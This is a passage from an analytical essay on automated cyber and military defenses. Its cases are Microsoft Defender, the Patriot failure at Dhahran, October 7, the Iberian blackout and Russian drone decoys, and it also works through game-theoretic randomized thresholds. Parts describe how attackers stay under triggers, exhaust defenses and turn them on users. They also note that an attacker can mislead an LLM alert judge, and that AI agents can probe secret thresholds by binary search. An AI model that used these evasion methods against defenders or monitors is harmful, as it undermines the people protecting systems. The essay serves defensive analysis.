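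The simulated company also suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company with 200 employees would. This makes the automatic policy look more accurate than it would be in practice. In the simulation, it took about 14 correct actions and 2 mistaken ones a day, so one action in eight was a mistake. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, it would take about 0.14 correct actions a day and still make 2 mistakes, or about 14 mistakes for every attacker it cut off. A real company would need far more accurate software to match the simulation's error rate.

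### What Microsoft reports from real networks

Microsoft claims that kind of accuracy for automatic attack disruption, a feature that suspends accounts and isolates machines during an attack. It says the detection rules behind these actions are right at least 99 percent of the time in real use. Microsoft first runs new rules in an audit mode, in which they flag attacks without acting, and releases only the ones that do well. Customers write their own playbooks but not these rules. They decide whether to use the feature and which accounts and devices to exempt, though Microsoft advises against exemptions.

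The trade site Cyber Security News gives Microsoft's totals for one six-month period as 120,000 accounts contained and 180,000 devices protected, in three minutes on average. It also gives a confidence level of more than 99.99 percent, which differs from the figure in Microsoft's documentation. At this scale, an error rate of 1 percent would mean 1,200 wrongly contained accounts, while a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 12. Neither rate measures how many attacks the feature missed.

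In August 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion at the company QNET in which the attacker used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious software. Microsoft's Defender software isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first serious alert, without needing anyone's permission. According to CyberExperts, isolation began 116 seconds after the alert and took another 12 seconds to complete. CyberExperts warns that a vendor's case study shows a best case.

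Containment went less smoothly in a February 2025 attack on a global shipping company. Microsoft (2025) reports that the disruption came 14 minutes after the first observation and stopped the attacker's encryption 68 seconds after it began. If both intervals ended at the same moment, almost 13 minutes passed between the first observation and the start of encryption, and the software may have needed that time to gather enough evidence to act.

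The most instructive case is a slow intrusion at an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices (Microsoft, 2026). The intruder already controlled an administrator's account and stole several more on the second day. Defender automatically contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to reach other machines. But the intruder had other accounts, and on the fifth day used them to send a policy across the network that would switch off Defender's protections.

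Defender responded by pausing new policies on 700 devices. About ten minutes later, the intruder tried to use the same route to spread ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. The pause stopped this attempt completely. But the intruder was also attacking machines directly and encrypted some before Defender cut off the accounts involved. Microsoft says about 97 percent of the devices under attack escaped encryption.

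In that case, the software gave the institution three days, but the intruder was still inside when they ended. Microsoft doesn't say what the institution's staff did during that time. Removing an intruder requires finding every stolen account, and approving the first five suspensions in advance does not speed up that search.

There is much less independent evidence. The closest is *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), an outside analysis of tests in which the US nonprofit MITRE imitated known attackers against security products. When the testers ran a long attack, 21 of 22 products blocked it, though at different steps. The products did worst on a test with only two steps, both of which copied system information much as an administrator might. The analysis concludes that a single step is seldom strong enough evidence for a product to respond, and it also found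 delays in protection. These were staged tests from several years ago, and they did not measure Microsoft's current feature in customers' networks. In the more recent *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent defending a test network took 48 minutes to contain an attacker, but it planned its own steps instead of following a playbook.

### Why false alarms hold automation back

Isolating a machine is quick. It took 12 seconds at QNET, and *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) also gives a figure of a few seconds, compared with about half an hour for scanning and updating the affected systems. Companies hold back from letting software isolate anything suspicious mainly because the software will sometimes be wrong.

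Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to let software act, because its actions can disrupt the business. Tamir, speaking for the company in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, said that everyone applauds when the software stops ransomware, but if it isolates machines over a false alarm, "then I've just disrupted operations significantly". For this reason, Microsoft at first excluded key systems from its automatic actions. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from a seller explaining its customers' doubts and its own caution, but the seller had good reason to play those doubts down.

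The cost of a mistake differs greatly from one machine to another. Let C be the cost of wrongly isolating a machine, L the extra damage an attacker would do while the defender waits for approval, and p the chance that the alert is real. Acting at once is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose that isolating an office laptop by mistake wastes 2 hours of work, and that waiting 40 minutes for the manager during a real attack allows 20 hours' worth of damage. Software should then isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above 2/22, or about 9 percent. If the machine is a server that 500 people rely on, isolating it by mistake for an hour wastes 500 hours of work. Even if waiting during a real attack would also do 500 hours' worth of damage, the software should isolate the server only when an attack is more likely than not.

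By this calculation, which treats mistakes as independent, a standard of 99 percent is much too strict for laptops. But mistakes may not be independent. One faulty rule can isolate thousands of machines in a morning, just as a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in 2024, and a customer who experiences this may turn the feature off permanently. An attacker could also, in some conditions, use the feature to disable all of an organization's accounts, according to a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

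Caution about false alarms also slows the defense. Software that must be almost certain before acting has to wait for a second or third suspicious step, which gives the attacker more time. This may explain the 13 minutes at the shipping company. Caution can therefore use up part of the time saved by not waiting for human approval.

### Which attacks it stops in time

With software as fast as QNET's, the hypothetical company would still need 5 minutes to notice the intruder, but only about 2 more to diagnose the problem and isolate the machine. Its whole response would take about 7 minutes instead of 56. Advance approval accounts for 40 of the 49 minutes saved, and most of the rest comes from faster diagnosis. Seven minutes is well under the average breakout time but too slow to contain the fastest intruders.

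That is a best case, and it applies to a fairly narrow group of attacks. The attacker has to behave in a way the rules already cover and take enough visible steps for the software to identify an attack with high confidence. It also helps if the attacker depends on one or two ordinary accounts or office computers. Many common ransomware attacks and stolen logins probably fit that description, at least in their early stages. For these, automatic containment can save nearly all the time a company would otherwise spend waiting for permission.

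Advance authorization closes much less of the speed gap when the attacker reaches an important server. CyberExperts notes that Defender's automatic isolation currently covers only workstations. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* explains that attackers often target the servers that control logins and network addresses, and that isolating one of these can disrupt the whole business. Microsoft therefore blocks only some of such a server's functions. This lets software act on machines that used to be off limits, but an intruder may still be able to use the functions left running.

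## When an attack is one the rules did not foresee

People who write rules in advance can cover only the attacks they imagine. Canale's detection rules, for instance, missed most attacks of types he had not tuned them to catch. A manager who approves each response also has blind spots, but may notice that something looks odd and ask about it before approving.

An unforeseen attack can make automatic defense rules fail in three ways. The trigger may miss the attack, so no response starts. The trigger may detect the attack but start the wrong response. Or several rules may each work as intended but cause harm in combination.

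### A trigger that missed its target

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

Patriot's radar first searches widely. When it picks up something that moves like a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last radar detection to predict where it will be next. The software then examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. An object that appears inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud.

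The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store the result. Going by GAO's figures, this lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error came to about 0.34 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
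|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances assume a missile flying at about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 m/s, which would reduce the last figure to about 575 meters but not change the conclusion. Israeli crews had measured a 20 percent shift in the gate after 8 hours, and Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

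Patriot's designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to operate for only a few hours in one place. The clock error would have mattered much less under those conditions. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place for longer and faced missiles two and a half times as fast.

Requiring a human to approve each shot would not have helped, because the battery was not tracking the Scud and an officer would have had no shot to approve or veto.

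### A response built for a smaller attack

Hamas began its assault across the Gaza border at 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023, and nine minutes later the Israeli army's Gaza Division activated a prepared plan, its highest alert for infiltrators. According to Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, the division assumed about 70 attackers would come from four to eight places. It had begun the day with 671 soldiers in the area. The first wave, which crossed before 7:00, numbered 1,175, and by noon about 5,500 people had crossed.

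Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that before the war, the army's Southern Command assumed the worst case was an infiltration by about 70 people from two places. The army had also thinned out its troops because it trusted the border barrier. That barrier was meant for mass protests and smaller infiltrations, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher quoted in Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, said the planners were thinking of an earlier episode in which Hezbollah fighters used a ladder to get over a high fence.

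PBS's *Failure at the Fence* explains that soldiers fired the barrier's machine guns by remote control after sensors raised an alert. The guns were therefore not automatic in the way Phalanx is, although accounts of the day often describe the barrier as automated. Hamas attacked the links between the soldiers and the guns. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that Hamas used drones of a kind that sells for as little as $6,500 to knock out cameras, communications and guns along a $1 billion fence.

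It is less clear how many guns the drones disabled. PBS, working with The Washington Post, verified videos of attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell how badly they were damaged. Another tower did fire on fighters near Kissufim. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the fence administration, told PBS that the more serious loss was the area's single control system. Israeli helicopter crews could shoot only if someone on the ground told them where each side's forces were, and nobody could do that with the system down. The rule protects Israeli troops from their own helicopters in a small incident, but it kept the helicopters from firing during the mass attack.

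At 9:40 the army authorized jets to kill anyone moving within a kilometer of the fence. Yaron Finkelman, who led Southern Command, later told investigators that an earlier discussion between commands could have brought air strikes an hour and a half sooner. A broader order signed beforehand would have made that discussion unnecessary. But headquarters had heard by 7:26 that Hamas was taking hostages, and jets firing at everyone near the fence could have killed hostages too.

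The invented company's laptop rule has a similar weakness. If a self-copying program infects 300 laptops in ten minutes, disconnecting them all would take 15 hours under the cap of 20 disconnections an hour.

### Protections that spread a blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened 49 experts to find out why. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes Europe's first blackout in which rising voltage caused power plants to disconnect from the grid one after another.

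Too much voltage can wreck equipment, so power plants have devices that disconnect them automatically when the voltage passes a limit. Many plants hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is power that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Disconnecting such a plant protects it, but the voltage then rises for the plants still connected because the plant no longer absorbs reactive power.

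Suppose a grid is running at 434 kilovolts (kV), and five plants are set to disconnect at 436, 438, 440, 442 and 444 kV. Each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. A surge of 2 kV brings the grid to 436 kV, and the first plant disconnects. That raises the voltage to 439 kV, so the second disconnects, which raises it to 442 kV. The third and fourth then disconnect together, which raises it to 448 kV, and the fifth disconnects too. If each disconnection had raised the voltage by only 1 kV, the grid would have reached 437 kV and lost only the first plant. A plant's owner can't tell from that plant's settings alone which of these will happen.

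In Spain, a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within two more seconds it lost another 928 MW across several regions. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the transformer.

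Another automatic defense, load shedding, then ran as designed. It cuts off some customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that there is too little generation. It could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and the Spanish government's report raised the possibility that it made matters worse, according to the energy news site Enlit. Cutting off customers lightens the load on power lines, and lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up.

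Even manual steps that followed an agreed procedure added to the problem. In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France twice saw power swinging back and forth across the grid. They cut exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research center, takes this as a reason to re-examine old procedures as the grid changes. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, goes further and calls the overlooked interaction between such swings and voltage stability the direct cause. The panel gave the swings a smaller role, as a condition that helped lead to the collapse.

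Some of the responses in the blackout were incorrect, so it is not a pure case of correct responses combining badly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's 472-page report, reports that some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. But even full compliance would have left hardly any margin, because Spain let its main network run at up to 435 kV and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

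The blackout also gives a reason to automate. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel wants the switching automated.

China's trading halts of January 2016 had a similar flaw, since the first halt gave traders a reason to sell before the second. Computer networks can fail the same way. If a rule disconnects any server that looks overloaded, that server's work moves to the others, which may then look overloaded too.

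### Watching for the damage instead of the method

A fixed rule can handle attacks nobody foresaw if it is triggered by an attack's effects rather than its method. An attacker can break into a laptop in countless ways, some never seen before, but ransomware has to encrypt files, and a thief has to move data out. The invented company's rule is triggered by such an effect: it disconnects a laptop that encrypts more than 200 files a minute. Some advocates of wide delegation would instead let AI agents work out a response to surprises on the spot, but changing the trigger is simpler.

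An attacker who guesses the threshold can stay just under it. At 199 files a minute, encrypting a laptop with 20,000 files takes about 100 minutes. The company needs 56 minutes to respond with ordinary approval, so if its other sensors notice the intruder, the manager has time to act. The trigger is therefore useful even when an attacker evades it, because the attacker has to slow down. But an attacker who controls 100 laptops could encrypt nearly 20,000 files a minute without exceeding the limit on any of them, so the company would also need a limit for the whole network.

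A lower threshold slows the attacker further but produces more false positives. Suppose in a normal month, 2 of the company's laptops exceed 200 files a minute, mostly because of encrypted backups, and 60 laptops exceed 50. Lowering the threshold to 50 would make the attacker take almost seven hours per laptop. If each mistaken disconnection wastes 2 hours of work, it would also increase the work lost each month from 4 hours to 120.

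Data theft is harder to catch this way, because the harm depends little on the volume. A file of 10,000 scrambled passwords might take up one megabyte, less than many photographs. A limit on outgoing data low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary email. Disconnection is also too late once the file has left, whereas a minute into an encryption attack it still saves most of the files.

The Iberian blackout shows a deeper limit of effect-based triggers. The plants' protection devices reacted to high voltage whatever its cause, and together they still brought down the grid. Load shedding was also triggered by an effect, but its designers had chosen frequency, and the danger that day was voltage. Effect-based triggers can detect an unfamiliar method of attack, but they don't ensure that the response suits the attack or that several responses work together, and designers still have to anticipate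 which effect to measure.

Default-deny rules go further and block everything that nobody has approved. A company might let its computers run only programs on a list, so that a new malicious program fails to start even if no one has ever seen it. But the people who write the rules must now foresee all legitimate activity. If the invented company has 500 employees and each needs an unlisted program once every 50 working days, the rule blocks 10 harmless programs a day, or about 200 a month. With one real attack a month, the rule blocks about 200 harmless programs for each attack it stops. At 15 minutes each, the approvals take about 50 hours of work a month.

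Default-deny is much more practical for a machine that does one job, such as a cash register or the controller of an electrical substation, because it may go years without needing a new program. On an office network, default-deny mostly moves the wait for approval from the defenders to everyone else. It also does little against an attacker who uses permitted tools, as the one at QNET did. In air defense, it would mean firing at any aircraft that failed to identify itself, which could include an airliner with a broken radio.

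A default-deny rule also needs something strong enough to enforce it. Nobody was allowed to cross the Gaza fence by any method, but Hamas fighters blew holes in it within minutes.

### Finding the gaps before an attacker does

An expiry date can protect against a fault that nobody has discovered. The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours at a time, so the Army could have required a restart every few hours without knowing about the rounding error. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The battery could not have detected targets during a restart, but crews could presumably have chosen quiet moments.

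The Army knew that something was wrong. It received the Israeli measurements on February 11, two weeks before the Scud hit, and released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned Patriot crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that no one would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they did not use the Israeli data to calculate the limit, which would have taken one multiplication. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the strike.

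Expiry is also risky, because a rule may lapse before anyone has agreed on a replacement. UKERC notes that Spain's grid operator had already identified the weakness in voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements. If the old requirements had expired in the meantime, the grid might have had none. For protections that people can't safely do without, a compulsory review by a fixed date makes more sense than automatic expiry.

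Exercises test a plan only against the attacks that the organizers choose to rehearse. *IDF probe* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that an army inquiry into the fall of the Paga outpost, where 18 people died on October 7, found that the troops there had never drilled for a large-scale assault. An Israeli military official told reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario", according to the German broadcaster DW.

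But some Israelis had imagined it. The army had a file on a possible Hamas attack, known as Jericho Wall, and Zitun reports that Finkelman ordered preparations based on it at a meeting in July 2022, but no action followed. Hamas had also posted videos of its fighters training on models of Israeli compounds. So the plan for 70 attackers persisted mainly because the army thought a larger attack implausible, and an exercise designed by the same people would probably have used the same number. Giora Eiland, a retired general, suggested a better test to Globes, in which planners ask how bad an unlikely attack would be and how cheaply they could prepare for it, as well as how likely it is.

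A red team, a group that attacks its own side's defenses with permission, is less bound by what the rule writers expect. Its members could try encrypting files at 199 a minute, or on 100 laptops at once, and the company would learn about both gaps without losing any data. Dangerous combinations of rules are much harder to find, because a company with 30 automatic rules has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three to test, and the order and timing of the triggers matter too.

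When the rules belong to different organizations, no single organization can run the test alone. The European panel therefore recommended regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers, though its recommendations are voluntary. It also wants operators to investigate whenever a plant disconnects unexpectedly, even if this causes no trouble at the time. These small failures can reveal a wrong setting even if no one has imagined the disaster it could contribute to. Large failures elsewhere can do the same. The panel found that the causes of the Iberian blackout closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in southeastern Europe.

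## How attackers exploit defenses that react predictably

The Patriot's clock error and the Iberian blackout were accidents, but an attacker who knows how a defense reacts can deliberately make it fail. The attacker can stay below the threshold that triggers the defense, use up its capacity to respond, set it off against the people it protects, or provoke it, either to start a wider conflict or to learn how it works.

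### Staying below the trigger

An attacker can avoid triggering a limit of 200 encrypted files a minute by encrypting 199. Waiting can also work. In 2017 IBM X-Force, IBM's security research group, studied QakBot, a malicious program that stole from companies' bank accounts. QakBot's installer did nothing for its first 10 to 15 minutes on a computer. Many companies run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where software monitors what they do, but only for a limited time. The delay was probably meant to outlast that check.

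Russia has evaded Ukraine's air defenses by changing how its drones fly and sound. It flew them higher to get above the reach of guns on the ground, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). Ukraine's detection network included microphones that recognized the older drones by the sound of their piston engines. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Russia replaced those engines with jets. The main purpose was speed, but jets also sound different. When a language model judges the alerts, an attacker can supply an innocent explanation, as in Canale's tests.

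### Exhausting the response

A defense can run out of interceptors, spare machines or staff time. Suppose a missile battery has 20 interceptors and a rule to fire two at each incoming missile. Each interceptor hits with probability 0.8, so a missile survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If ten missiles arrive, the battery fires all 20 interceptors, and 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 missiles get through on average.

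Now suppose the attacker adds ten decoys that the radar can't tell from missiles. The battery can fire at only 10 of the 20 objects, and on average five of those are missiles. The other five missiles get through, along with 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 of the five it fires at. The total is 5.2 missiles, 13 times as many as before.

The two-shot rule causes much of this. If the battery fired one interceptor at each of the 20 objects, 10 × 0.2 = 2 missiles would get through on average. Firing two shots per target works better against ten missiles alone, but an attacker who knows the battery will always follow that rule can make it waste half its interceptors.

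A saturation attack presents more targets, real or false, than the defense can engage at once. Russia has used this method heavily against Ukraine. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that launches of Shahed drones, an Iranian design, rose from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 by March 2025. Late in 2024, Russia also began using a decoy that looks like a Shahed on radar, which Ukrainian forces call Parody, according to DroneXL (2024). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) classes 3,065 of the 5,131 drones Russia launched in December 2025 as strike drones and the other 40 percent as decoys.

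Another decoy, the Gerbera, costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. At those prices, adding 40 decoys to 60 Shaheds gives the defenders two-thirds more targets and raises the attacker's costs by only about 3 percent. Frontliner says that Ukraine's air defenses cannot tell the two apart. Even if they could, ignoring the decoys would be dangerous because some can carry explosives, as a Ukrainian spokesman warned in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

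Whether decoys are worth their cost depends on the price of an interceptor. The battery in the example would need 20 more interceptors to get back to 0.4 missiles. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the newest Patriot interceptor at $3.9 million, so 20 would cost $78 million, while ten Gerberas cost about $25,000. But Ukraine makes interceptor drones for about $1,000 each, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*. These drones can't stop a ballistic missile, but they can catch a propeller drone, and 20 of them cost less than the ten decoys.

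Once Ukraine had enough of these interceptors, saturation worked less well. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, found that Russia's mass attacks in May 2026 succeeded no more often than smaller, scattered ones. Russia launched a record 7,503 long-range drones that month, and Ukraine failed to intercept 634, down from 1,077 in October 2025.

Russia then switched to faster drones. It launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). These cost several times as much as the propeller models, but they can reach 600 kilometers per hour, too fast for most interceptor drones. Ukraine had to use F-16 fighters, AI-aimed gun turrets, and scarce missiles instead (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid*). Shooting down one jet drone costs from $2,000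 to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief said the country was stopping 80 percent of them by December (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

Attackers can exhaust a defense with real missiles alone. In the first 39 days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 most modern Patriot interceptors, and replacements take about three and a half years to arrive. Korte (2026) reports that by late July, CSIS analysts estimated that 759 to 827 were left. According to Small Wars Journal, Senator Roger Wicker said that the United States was firing $4 million Patriots at cheap drones. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* says that this was rare, though US forces and Gulf states did fire air-to-air missiles, some costing $1 million each, at drones.

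Interceptor shortages then affect later decisions. Israel appears to have let some cluster-warhead missiles through to save its better interceptors, according to a JINSA report cited by Fox News. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that the United States and its partners may have to take more risks with interceptions, which could mean firing one interceptor where they used to fire two. The shortage has probably hurt Ukraine too. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation links it to a fall in Ukraine's success rate against ballistic missiles, from 37 percent in early 2026 to 17 percent in April.

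### Turning the defense on its own users

Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords, so that nobody can keep guessing. But anyone who knows a username can trigger the lock on purpose, without knowing the password. If the invented company locks an account for half an hour after five wrong attempts, an attacker can lock out all 500 employees with 2,500 attempts, and together they lose 250 hours of work.

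QakBot did this to several companies. It spread by trying common passwords on other machines in the network, and the failed attempts triggered the lockout rule. IBM X-Force saw hundreds to thousands of users locked out in quick succession, unable to reach their computers or the company's servers. An IBM researcher told Threatpost that the lockouts were a side effect. The criminals wanted access to bank accounts and would probably have preferred to go unnoticed.

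In October 2024 someone turned other people's automatic defenses against Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers that helps people use the internet anonymously. The attacker sent connection requests to many computers and forged the return address so that the requests seemed to come from Tor's servers. Security software at the receiving end reported the apparent scanning to the companies that host Tor's servers, and some blocked or suspended the servers.

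*Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that only a few relays went offline and Tor's users noticed nothing. But the attack took very little effort. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, a relay operator describes a case where nine forged connection attempts over two days were enough to produce a complaint, which the hosting company passed on. Some of the people handling complaints refused to investigate, which gus says made the damage worse.

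Attackers can also turn public warnings against the people they protect. A Ukrainian official told reporters that Russia was sending one or two drones at a time toward the Kharkiv region to keep the air raid alerts going around the clock. If the authorities sound the alarm for every drone, two drones can disrupt a whole city, but if they don't, one of those drones may kill people who had no warning.

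### Provoking a reaction

Automatic retaliation is more dangerous to provoke than an automatic lockout. Suppose a country has authorized its software to disable any foreign server that attacks its power grid. A third party could break into a server in a rival country and attack the grid from there. The software would then disable the rival's server, and the rival would see an unprovoked attack. If the rival had a similar rule, the two systems could exchange several strikes before any official had read an alert, even though both were working as designed. Containment largely avoids this danger because the country disconnects only its own machines.

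An attacker may also provoke a defense just to see how it reacts. If a laptop stays online at 150 files a minute and goes offline at 250, the attacker knows the limit is between those numbers. Military experts cited by Re: Russia in April 2026 believed Russia's long waves of drones were partly meant to expose weak points in Ukraine's air defenses. The waves may also have been long because Russia had few launch sites.

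### When a random trigger beats a fixed one

Secrecy would make these attacks harder, but a rule that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Game theorists study this problem with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked on computing the leader's best commitment in 2006. In 2009, Kiekintveld and colleagues defined security games, in which a defender has too few guards or sensors to cover every target and an attacker chooses which to attack. Police at Los Angeles airport used a model of this kind to place checkpoints and dogs.

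*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example of why commitment can help. If both sides choose at the same time, the leader gets 1 point, because one of its moves is always better and the follower can count on it. If the leader visibly commits to the other move, the follower's best reply changes and the leader gets 2 points. Visibly committing to a coin toss between the two moves earns the leader 2.5. The paper credits von Stengel and Zamir (2010) with the general result that a leader who can commit to the right mix of moves never does worse than without commitment, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor.

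Advance authorization is a commitment of this kind. A manager might hesitate to shut down a sales server on the busiest day of the year, and an attacker could rely on that. A published rule that software will shut the server down anyway makes attacking that day less attractive.

An attacker can learn from a fixed, visible rule what the defense doesn't cover. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes and a single perfect sensor. An attacker who can see where the defender puts the sensor takes the other route.

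The invented company faces a similar problem in choosing whether its laptop rule should disconnect laptops at 200 files a minute or at 50. False alarms waste 4 hours of work a month at the higher threshold and 120 at the lower one. Suppose there is one attack a month. A successful fast attack, at 199 files a minute, does 400 hours' worth of damage, while a successful slow one, at 49, does 100. The attacker gains 4 points from a successful fast attack and 1 from a successful slow one, and loses 2 if the software cuts the attack off.

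| Company's threshold | Fast attack (199 a minute) | Slow attack (49 a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 a minute | Company loses 404 hours; attacker gains 4 | Company loses 104 hours; attacker gains 1 |
| 50 a minute | Company loses 120 hours; attacker loses 2 | Company loses 220 hours; attacker gains 1 |

If the attacker knows that the threshold is always 200, the attacker does best by attacking fast, and the company loses 404 hours. If the threshold is always 50, the attacker goes slowly and the company loses 220 hours.

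The company could instead pick the threshold at random each day, using 50 on 60 percent of days, and announce the odds but not the day's result. A fast attack would then gain the attacker 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, less than the 1 point from a slow attack, so the attacker goes slowly. The company loses an average of 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 104, or about 174 hours, which is better than either fixed threshold because it keeps most of the strict rule's deterrent effect with fewer false alarms.

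This works only while the day's threshold stays secret. If attackers can learn it before attacking, they will attack slowly on strict days and fast on lenient ones. The company then loses 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 404, or about 294 hours, much more than it would lose by using the strict threshold every day.

The odds need a safety margin too. At 50 percent, the fast and slow attacks are worth the same to the attacker, and someone who slightly underestimates how often the strict threshold applies will attack fast. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) tested this problem in randomly generated games with five targets. When attackers had seen only a limited number of the defender's choices, the theoretically ideal commitment did badly on average, and commitments designed to be robust did much better. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) stresses that the argument holds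 only if the attacker watches the defender for a while before acting, so announced odds won't deter a criminal who attacks thousands of companies without studying any of them.

### What the countermeasures cost

Secret thresholds also cause problems for honest users. An employee who doesn't know the limit can't plan a backup to stay under it, and outsiders can't check whether the rule is reasonable. Known thresholds affect honest people too. For example, traders may sell early because a halt is near.

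A cap on automatic responses, such as the laptop rule's limit of 20 disconnections an hour, prevents an attacker from using the rule to shut down the whole company. But the attacker could use up the cap by triggering the rule on 20 unimportant laptops, then encrypt a twenty-first without the rule disconnecting it. The company could reserve some of the hourly disconnections for its most valuable machines, but fewer would then be available to protect the rest.

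According to the forum post *Someone is attacking Tor right now*, Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise asked hosting companies during the attack to ignore complaints about this type of scanning if the complaints named certain Tor addresses. This protected list would have stopped the wrongful suspensions at once. It would also have protected anyone who took over one of those servers and used it for scanning, so such a list should be short and temporary.

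IBM X-Force suggests an emergency account that lets security staff restore service while everyone else is locked out, but that account then becomes an obvious target for attackers. IBM also recommends creating a decoy administrator account that raises an alarm whenever anyone tries to use it. If staff have no reason to use it, almost any attempt is suspicious, so there should be very few false positives. The decoy takes few resources, but staff have to keep it convincing, and an attacker who recognizes it can set off the alarm on purpose as a distraction.

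Human review is most useful when many triggers occur together. One locked account probably means an employee forgot a password, but if 300 lock within five minutes, a person can quickly see that someone is abusing the rule and can block the machine sending the wrong passwords instead of the accounts. But a real fast attack also produces many triggers at once. If the invented company's software paused to wait for the manager after the tenth disconnection, the 40-minute delay would return in the middle of the worst attacks. It would be safer to keep disconnecting laptops up to the hourly limit while someone investigates, since reconnecting them is easy. Stopping to check makes more sense for lockouts, where the response does most of the harm.

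### Attackers that can probe cheaply

AI agents make it much easier to find out how a defense reacts. If a secret threshold could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000 files a minute, an attacker can find it in about ten tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. A person could do that too, but an agent that issues about 1,500 commands an hour (CrowdStrike's estimate) can repeat the search every day on hundreds of networks. The invented company would then lose 294 hours a month with its random threshold instead of 174, and would do better to use the strict threshold all the time.

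How practical this probing is depends on what happens when a test crosses the threshold. About half of those ten tests would set off the trigger, and each time the attacker would lose a laptop and an analyst would be alerted. An attacker with 100 stolen laptops could keep testing despite those losses, but an attacker with only one could not. The company can make probing harder by investigating the first few disconnections and changing the threshold after each one. The NCSC found that today's AI agents are noisy, so a defender has a good chance of noticing the search before it is finished.

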